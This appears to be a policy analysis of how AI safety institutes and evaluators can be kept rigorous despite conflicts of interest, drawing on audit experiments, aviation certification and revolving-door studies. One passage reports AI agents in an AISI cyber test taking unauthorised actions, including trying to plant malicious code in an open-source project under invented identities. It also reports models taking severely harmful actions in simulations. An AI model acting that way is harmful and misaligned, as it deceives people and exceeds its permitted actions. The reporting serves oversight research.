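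The size of the error depends on how closely their successes go together. Let a and b be the shares of all faults that the two teams find. If they work independently, both find a given fault with probability ab. If they share methods, the probability is higher, ab + c, and on average the estimate comes out at roughly:

Estimated total = true total × ab / (ab + c)

In the example, a is 12/40 and b is 10/40, so ab is 0.075. Six of the 40 faults, or 0.15, are on both teams' lists, so c is also 0.075 and the estimate is half the true total. But nobody can calculate c from the two lists, because that requires knowing the true total. An institute should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum whenever the teams have similar methods. If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate will be too high. If one team tests only cyberattacks and the other tests only biology, they will find no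 faults in common, and the formula will give an infinite total.

Sharing answers would make both teams look more thorough, so each should give its list of faults to a third party before seeing the other's. The third party must also decide what counts as the same fault. Attackers can word a harmful request in endless ways, so it makes sense to count underlying weaknesses rather than individual prompts.

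AISI and its American counterpart have jointly tested several models, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. Their results are not independent, because the two institutes test together and share research and methods. They could instead work separately on the same version of a model for the first two weeks, exchange sealed lists of their findings, and then continue together. They would duplicate some work, but each would get a rough idea of what it was missing.

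### Keeping score of forecasts

In 2023 AISI's mission was to minimise surprise. Surprise can be measured if the institute says in advance how likely it thinks something is. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each forecast, take the probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over n forecasts:

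Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster averages 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 90% averages a worse 0.25. A forecaster can still cheat by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose them.

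The forecasting questions also need to concern fairly common events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2.5% chance of happening in any year. An institute that forecasts 2.5% every year would have an average Brier score of 0.0244, where lower is better, and one that always forecasts 0% would average 0.0250. It would take many centuries of scores to tell them apart. Forecasts about what AI models will be able to do in six months give useful scores much sooner, and they test knowledge an institute needs before it can warn anyone.

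AISI's work on cyberattacks shows how useful a record of forecasts could be. It measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In December 2025 AISI reported that this length was doubling about every eight months, which it called an estimated upper bound. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In May it reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had gone well beyond both trends.

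The difference in doubling time matters for planning. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with an 80% success rate. A year later, that task length would be 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months, and 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Nobody can fairly give AISI a Brier score for these figures, because it attached no probabilities to future events and said that neither its December report nor the later trend was a forecast. It had also called eight months an upper bound, which is consistent with a faster rate. But AISI says it tracks progress to help governments prepare, and an official preparing for next year has to turn the trend into a forecast anyway, knowing the data less well than AISI does.

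Suppose that in November 2025 two analysts had estimated the chance that the task length would at least double within six months. One trusted the eight-month trend and said 30%, while the other suspected that progress was speeding up and said 75%. The new models came out well above even the faster trend, so the first analyst would score 0.49 and the second about 0.06, where lower is better. The second analyst could have been lucky on a single question, but scores on a few dozen would show whose judgment to trust.

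AISI checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range shows that no single past model was responsible for the trend, but it could be misread as a limit on how far future models might depart from it. The next two models departed a long way. A forecast should include a separate range for future models, which would normally be much wider.

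Such forecasts can be scored only if the tests are hard enough to measure what AI can do. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate the length of task that AI can complete. AISI has also found that changing the token limit affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. Forecasters therefore need to fix the tasks and the limit in advance, and someone else should announce the result.

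### Advice that developers take

Institutes are often proud of how many of their recommendations developers adopt. This number is more closely tied to preventing harm than the number of tests they run, because a fault that nobody fixes remains a danger. But developers are most likely to adopt advice that takes little money or effort, or that they were going to follow anyway, and an institute can raise its adoption rate by favoring such advice.

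Suppose one institute makes 20 recommendations and developers adopt 19, but they had already planned 18 of those, so the institute has changed one thing. Another institute also makes 20, and developers adopt eight, of which they had already planned two. Its adoption rate is 40% instead of 95%, but it has changed six things.

To tell these cases apart, someone needs to know what the developer intended before it heard the advice. A developer could give a third party a dated list of its planned fixes before it receives the institute's findings. The developer might list every fix it can think of to avoid looking careless, so the list should include deadlines and name the staff responsible. For general advice, public information may be enough. On 12 October 2026 AISI published its view of the technical practices that leading developers most urgently need. Anyone could record what each company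 was doing on that date and check again a year later.

Rejected recommendations are also informative. A developer may reject one because it is expensive or because it is wrong, and outside experts can help judge which. If developers never reject any, the institute is probably not asking for much. An institute could publish the number of serious recommendations that developers rejected and, once it is safe, what they were. It should also repeat its attacks after developers say they have fixed a weakness, because a company can adopt a recommendation on paper and leave the weakness in place.

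## What happens when the company tested controls access and payment?

An institute can repeat its attacks on a repaired model only if the developer gives it access again. Many private evaluators need both money and access from the companies they test. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that this dependence can create a conflict of interest, and that selling those companies other services can too. The best evidence of how dependence affects reports comes from a study of pollution auditors in India. Researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, then checked both the reports and the pollution.

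### Auditors hired by the factories they audited

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its wastewater and smoke, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reporting.

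*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

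The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
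| Who checked the readings? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year only |

College staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late in that year, the colleges also visited some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

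### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Reporting a reading just under the limit protects the client and costs less than proving that a plant is very clean.

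Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, and auditors under the old rules reported 29 percentage points more. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, eliminating about 80% of the false reports.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

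About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants strongly influence this estimate. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had the plant's power cut off more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. AISI has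 no such penalties, so even honest reports might change little at a developer that does not want to act on them.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each separately. The changes probably depended on one another. Central payment would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and auditors could pocket higher fees if nobody checked their work. The bonus may have had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to plants under the old rules, when the bonus began at the start of the second year. But anything else that changed then for the plants under the new rules could have caused the jump.

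The researchers tentatively estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Re-checks are harder in AI testing because a second team may miss the same faults as the first. Re-checks would work best if some of the models or test logs contained planted faults.

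### How AISI lost access to a model

The British government funds AISI, so developers cannot cut its budget. But they can refuse it access to their models, which gives them much the same power as a Gujarat factory that could replace its auditor. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had access. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

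AISI lost a good deal by not having access to Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic had said a year earlier that it gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with unpublished versions and internal security information. The public can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 will do. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but AISI could not check that claim without access to the model.

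Anthropic may have been reacting to criticism and trying to avoid more bad publicity. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of a cyber test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an AI agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and investigators found no real harm.

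Pressure from the US government is the other plausible reason. AISI said in a letter published in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express also mentioned reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. After the export restrictions in June, Anthropic would have had reason to comply even if it had no dispute with AISI.

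The ban on all foreign users is better explained by American pressure than by a company wanting to punish AISI, which would not have required excluding other foreign users. But Ticong points out that Mythos 5 was also restricted to selected American organisations, and AISI was still allowed to test it. Nobody has publicly established why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently.

What Britain can do depends on why a company withholds access. A law requiring companies to give AISI access would help if a company were simply avoiding criticism, but it would help much less if the American government had forbidden the company to share the model. Anthropic would then have to break one country's law or the other's, or stop selling in Britain. Gentler reports might please a company, but they would not change an American policy that applied to every British tester.

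In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list every model, so the announcement does not show that Anthropic had given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan credited talks with the United States, but said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

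### Does AISI soften its reports?

Even an honest director might have a reason to soften a report. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, and a blunt public report raises the chance that it shuts the institute out for a year from 5% to 20%. On average, the institute would test 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 fewer models because of the report. A director might reasonably prefer milder wording, especially if the developer has already received the full findings in private. But the public would know less about the danger, and the developer would learn that threatening to refuse access works.

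There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a report in this way. AISI published its findings on Mythos 5 while it depended on Anthropic for access to the next model, which is evidence against such softening. But this is only one case, and outsiders cannot see the findings AISI keeps private.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to check whether AISI's need for access softens its reports. Outside experts could read the raw logs of several evaluations without knowing who made the models, rate how serious the findings were, and compare their ratings with AISI's reports. Some models are free for anyone to download, so their developers cannot refuse access. If AISI's reports were milder than the experts' ratings only for models that developers can withhold, its need for access would be the likely reason. Another warning sign would be a cluster of results just below the level at which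 a developer has promised to add safeguards, like the cluster of pollution readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat.

AISI could also make refusals more embarrassing by publishing a list of the models it asked to test, with the dates and the developers' answers. It did part of this for one model in its September letter. Independent evaluators have started to set their own terms. Dave and colleagues report that a group called the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for model access, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. None of this would help with testers who go easy on a company because they hope to work there later.

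### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Evaluators depend even more on a company when the regulator lets the company's own employees do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and delegates some of this work to employees of the manufacturers. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) reports that Congress has encouraged this delegation. These employees know the aircraft well and save the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers. But they are supposed to report problems to the FAA while their employer controls their salary and promotion.

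Boeing's 737 MAX showed what can go wrong when a company's own employees do the regulator's work. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds, but congressional investigators found that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work.

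Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after what the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* calls "intense congressional scrutiny" following the crashes. The text posted by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) addresses several of these failures. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating approval of features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, unless the task is routine. A manufacturer that knowingly hides safety-critical information can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

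The act also gives the FAA more control over who does its work. Since January 2022, manufacturers have needed its approval for each new employee they choose for this work, and the FAA can withdraw that approval at any time. Managers at airliner manufacturers face fines if they harass or threaten these employees to influence their findings. Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may stop these employees from talking to FAA staff.

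Another section bans the FAA from rewarding its employees for meeting schedules, quotas or deadlines for aircraft certificates. Such rewards can lead people to neglect careful work. But the ban covers only FAA employees, so it does not stop Boeing from paying a bonus for an on-time certificate to an engineer who is checking the aircraft for the FAA.

The act therefore added checks but still let the manufacturer choose and pay the candidates. It is hard to tell whether that is enough. The act required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, which produced 53 recommendations in September 2024, including 44 for Boeing and seven for the FAA, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The FAA agreed with all of them. The number of recommendations shows that much still needed fixing almost four years after the act, but not whether Boeing's employees had become more willing to report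 problems. The FAA could measure that by re-checking a random sample of the employees' findings.

AI safety institutes already rely on developers' staff for information they cannot get themselves. A government could give those staff the right to speak to the institute without asking a manager first, even if the institute had no power to inspect the model.

### Should a government pay for catches or punish misses?

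If the government takes over paying evaluators from the company, it still has to decide what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of paying private evaluators. Under a bounty, the evaluator gets paid only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, a form of clawback, the evaluator always gets paid but has to return the money if it misses an unsafe company.

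In the model, an evaluator can be careful or careless. Being careful costs one extra unit of money and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless evaluator catches nobody. The payment is 1.2 units. Companies first see how careful the evaluator is and then decide whether to skip safety work, which lets them develop AI faster. The evaluator's average profit depends on how the companies behave:

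| Companies are | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Clawback, careful | Clawback, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why the bounty fails. Companies behave well when the evaluator is careful, so it finds no violations and earns no bounty. It does better by testing less, and the companies then become unsafe. The bounty in this example is also too small to cover the cost of careful testing, even when every company is unsafe. A larger bounty would cover that cost, but it would not help in the last row, where there are no unsafe companies to find.

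The clawback works better in the last row because a careless evaluator lets unsafe companies through and loses its payment. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 evaluators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. The bounty left evaluators careless, while the clawback often kept them careful. But evaluators can become complacent under the clawback if the companies are going to be safe anyway, because a careless evaluator then earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2.

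All of this assumes that the government discovers every miss. The researchers acknowledge that the government would need another institution to monitor the companies. But if that institution could reliably spot every unsafe company, the government would hardly need the private evaluators.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let g be the payment, C the extra cost of careful testing, and d the probability that a miss comes to light. If companies are safe only when the evaluator is careful, a careful evaluator earns g − C. A careless one keeps its payment whenever nobody discovers the miss, so it earns g(1 − d) on average. Being careful pays better when:

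g − C > g(1 − d), which means g > C/d

If careful testing costs an extra 1 and the payment is 1.2, the government must discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers only 10%, the payment must be more than ten times the extra cost. Dangerous faults in AI models can stay hidden for years, so the real rate may be closer to 10% than to 83%.

The government could instead demand a large deposit from each evaluator and keep it if the evaluator misses a fault. That would raise the penalty without raising the payment, but small evaluators might not be able to afford the deposit. Even good evaluators miss faults, so some of them might leave the market. Under any clawback, the evaluator and the developer also both benefit if nobody looks for missed faults once the model is on sale.

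Random re-checks can reveal misses before they cause harm. If a second team re-tested one model in five and found 60% of the missed faults, d would be 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and the payment would still need to be more than eight times the extra cost. The Gujarat bonus was far smaller, with a gap of only 17,500 rupees per audit between the best and worst pay, yet reporting became much more accurate. One likely reason is that each auditor took many readings, so regular cheating would soon show up in a 20% sample. An AI evaluator tests few models but produces many logs, so re-checking a sample of the logs may work better than re-testing a few whole models.

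### Licensed auditors for AI developers

A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives has proposed a national system of private AI auditors. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a risk management framework for their models and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check it. America's CAISI would license these auditors and receive their reports. It would also get $300 million over three years, or about ten times its current annual budget.

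The draft has an important advantage over voluntary testing because it would require developers to give auditors enough access to company materials. An auditor would also have to judge whether the framework itself was adequate, since a developer could otherwise pass by promising very little and keeping its promise.

But the arrangement looks a lot like the old system in Gujarat, where the law required audits, auditors needed a licence, and the regulator received the reports. If "retain" means that developers choose and pay their auditors, they can shop for lenient ones, and auditors can win business by being lenient. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports on a large scale even though the regulator could withdraw their licences, so the same threat from CAISI might not prevent false reports.

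Congress could avoid repeating that mistake by having CAISI assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all large developers pay into. CAISI could then re-check a sample of the auditors' work and base part of their pay on accuracy. The Gujarat study was only one experiment in one industry, but it is much better evidence for these changes than any we have for licensing auditors alone.

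Random assignment would be harder with AI developers than with textile factories. An auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, so frequently changing auditors would waste a lot of work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. There may also be only a handful of qualified auditors, and a developer could offer all of them other paid work. CAISI would need to restrict those contracts as well, or developers could still reward lenient auditors.

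The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, this might prevent states from introducing stricter rules on how developers choose and pay their auditors.

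## How do pay and later jobs affect an evaluator's judgment?

Evaluators on a government salary don't depend on a developer for their current pay, but they may hope to work for one later. This revolving door could lead officials to go easy on firms that might hire them. It could also lead them to work harder and be stricter, because firms want to hire people who are good at the job. Studies of patent examiners, credit analysts, government lawyers and bank supervisors have found evidence for both effects.

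### Reputation instead of a bonus

Government testers seldom earn large bonuses, but good work may bring them a promotion or a better job later. Economists call this incentive "career concerns". Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole applied the idea to government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns* (1999) and showed that officials' effort depends on what outsiders can see.

In a simple version of the model, a tester's visible result is:

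y = θ + a + ε

Here θ is talent, a is effort and ε is luck. Employers see only y. They expect a certain amount of effort and treat a better result than expected as a sign of talent, although some of it may be luck. If T is the variance of talent among testers and L is the variance of luck, each extra unit of y raises the employers' estimate of the tester's talent by:

k = T / (T + L)

If employers pay w for each unit of estimated talent, and one more unit of effort raises the estimate of a tester's talent by k, that effort earns the tester wk. When luck hides most of the differences in talent, k is close to zero, so extra effort earns almost nothing.

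A successful attack is much easier to verify than a clean result, so testers can advance their careers by finding weaknesses but gain little from a careful search that finds none.

Having many tasks also weakens the incentive. If n equally noisy tasks all draw on the same talent, an extra unit of output on any one of them raises the estimate by only:

T / (nT + L)

Employers have already learned about the tester from the other tasks, so each result changes their opinion less. If T and L are equal, the reward for a unit of effort falls from 0.5w with one task to 0.2w with four, and total effort falls too. A vague mission weakens the incentive further, because employers can't tell whether a poor result means low talent or that the official was pursuing a different goal. AISI's mission of giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks may be vague enough to have this effect.

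### Patent examiners and credit analysts who were lenient

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, where many examiners leave to join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.

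Patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lower figures come from comparing each examiner's decisions across firms while allowing for differences between the firms. Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

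Patent examiners who later left for law firms were also more lenient to some firms that never hired them. Firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer had a grant rate about five percentage points higher. An innocent reason for favouring a future employer, such as admiring its work, would not easily explain this. These examiners were also more lenient to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to want to live, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The bias towards future employers was weaker in years when firms were hiring few people.

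These examiners had a financial reason to please law firms. After two years, they typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000 including incentive pay, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding would have the same effect as a secret deal.

Credit analysts showed a narrower bias. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other firms. The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

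### Lawyers and analysts who did better work

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them later joined private law firms.

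In one study, SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while they worked at the SEC. Lawyers whose new firm was at the 75th percentile for this kind of work had won 28% more in damages than those whose firm was at the 50th. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

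Some outcomes were weaker, however, when these lawyers were based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also could not include cases that the SEC investigated and then dropped, where a favour would be easiest to hide. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, thought the study's limitations were too great for meaningful conclusions. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

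*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) uses a better measure of quality. Kempf studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and their 24,406 ratings of complex securities, such as bundles of loans. A separate team at Moody's later corrected ratings that turned out to be wrong, so she could measure each analyst's accuracy without relying on the analyst's own judgment. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points (78%) more likely to move to one of the leading investment banks that sold these securities.

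Banks might simply have hired the most talented analysts, so Kempf looked at how the same analysts' work changed when their chances of a banking job rose, for example because banks were hiring more. A one standard deviation increase in the chance of a job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. But the prospect of a job also encouraged favours, because being generous to a particular bank raised an analyst's chance of being hired there. Being generous to banks in general did not help. Kempf also found, according to ProMarket, that analysts' work on their future employers' securities got worse during their last year at Moody's.

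Evidence on bank supervisors is less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. The researchers think this fits poorly with the idea that banks reward leniency with jobs. They prefer "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire supervisors who understand the rules. But the study tracks career moves, not individual decisions, so it can't show whether the people who left had been strict. Hiring supervisors for their knowledge also creates a bias, because they gain when the rules are complicated. An AI tester could similarly gain from tests that only a few people know how to run.

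### What could explain both results

The effect of the revolving door differs between agencies, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) points out. The jobs differed in what the future employer wanted from the official's decisions and in whether anyone could tell good work from bad, which may explain much of the disagreement.

| Officials | What the future employer wanted | Who could judge the work | Result |
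|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Patents for its clients | Almost nobody, because supervisors mostly approved decisions without checking | Lenient to future and possible employers |
| Moody's analysts | High ratings for its own securities | A separate team that corrected ratings | More accurate overall, but worse on the future employer near the end |
| SEC lawyers | Skill in defending its clients | Opposing lawyers and the courts | Mostly stricter, with exceptions in Washington |

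The number of possible employers probably matters too. Suppose a harsh report lowers a tester's chance of an offer from the company tested by f, but raises the chance at each of the other n − 1 employers by s, because it shows skill. The expected number of offers changes by:

(n − 1)s − f

If f is ten percentage points and s is one, a harsh report improves the tester's prospects when there are more than 11 employers. With 50 employers, it increases the tester's offers by 0.39 on average, and with five it reduces them by 0.06. Patent examiners had many possible employers, but almost nobody could judge their work, so s was probably close to zero.

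Only a few leading developers could hire an AI tester. This makes leniency more tempting, unless the company being tested values testers who break its safeguards. It may well value them, because developers employ their own red teams.

An evaluator who wants such a job could be thorough in private and gentle in public. AISI reports its findings to the developer first, so the developer sees the tester's skill, while a blunt public report mostly embarrasses it. Security flaws would then be fixed well, but Parliament would be badly informed. The people who decide what to publish are usually more senior than the testers, and a developer may want to hire them for their contacts in government. The weaker results among SEC lawyers in Washington hint that hiring for contacts creates a greater risk than hiring for skill.

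### Hiring people who could earn more at a developer

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or short spells in government.

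Short tours bring in people who know the latest methods, but those people spend a larger share of their time close to leaving. The last year is half of a two-year tour, compared with 10% of a ten-year career. If AI testers behave like Kempf's analysts, their judgment of a future employer is least reliable in that last year.

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay scales, at salaries no higher than the vice president's. It would also authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice the current budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told the hearing that the centre needed closer to $100 million.

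The text also calls for a yearly report on staff shortages, with recommendations that could include borrowing staff from outside government. It sets no rules on staff owning shares, borrowed staff who will return to a developer, or the jobs staff take after leaving. Another clause requires the centre to get a company's consent before publishing information the company has shared. That might persuade companies to share more, but it would make it harder for other employers to see who had done good work, which weakens career concerns.

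Hiring from developers raises a separate worry that former employees will stay loyal to their old company. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a researcher who leaves an AI developer may still own its shares, whereas a lawyer who leaves a law firm doesn't usually own part of the companies the SEC prosecutes.

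General ethics rules cover some of these problems. Without a waiver, US federal employees, including CAISI's, commit a crime if they work on a specific matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job, or one in which they own more than a small amount of shares. After leaving, they can never lobby the government for someone else on a specific case they worked on personally, but they can still join the company involved. British civil servants, including AISI's, need permission to take some jobs soon after leaving, and the government can make them wait or set other conditions.

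These rules apply mainly once an official owns shares, has started talking to an employer or has left. They do much less about a tester who is only hoping for a job offer, as many of the patent examiners seem to have been.

### The chair of ARIA joins Anthropic

A dispute in Britain in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to manage a conflict of interest through recusal, which means asking someone to stay out of certain decisions. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, and had helped build the taskforce that became AISI. He did not test models at ARIA, so the case is evidence about conflict rules rather than biased testing.

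Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford planned to join Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). In August they agreed that he could still chair ARIA. He would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would make sure the company gained no advantage from information he had seen.

Clifford's new job, managing Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, became public on 2 September. ARIA already paid to use Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said he had played no part in ARIA's commercial talks with the company, and nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

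Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. The Business and Trade Committee then asked, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), whether the government would publish its assessments and review the rules on moving between senior public roles and technology companies.

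McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. He named the code of conduct that officials had followed but did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

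That omission matters because recusal works best when a decision affects one company and not its competitors. Clifford could easily leave the room while the board discussed a contract with Anthropic. It is harder to say whether he should have left when it discussed funding for a new kind of AI chip, which might help Anthropic, its rivals or both. To cover such cases, the September terms excluded him from decisions that might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit", but somebody still had to judge which decisions those were. An AISI director with a similar conflict would face this problem almost every day, since a harsh report on one developer can help another.

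Parliament got the minister's account of the August terms only after Clifford had resigned. The government had been more open when Clifford became the prime minister's AI adviser. A minister said then that Clifford's outside interests and the agreed safeguards were on the government's website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Publishing the August terms before he started at Anthropic would have taken little effort and let the committees object sooner.

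### What each remedy would cost

Higher pay would make jobs at developers less tempting and help keep experienced staff. An extra $100,000 a year for each of the 15 experts in H.R. 9363 would cost $1.5 million, or 7.5% of the annual budget in the bill. Even with the raise, pay would probably not match what a developer can offer. Kempf's results suggest that people may work less hard when they have less reason to impress an outside employer, although better pay might attract people who need less outside incentive.

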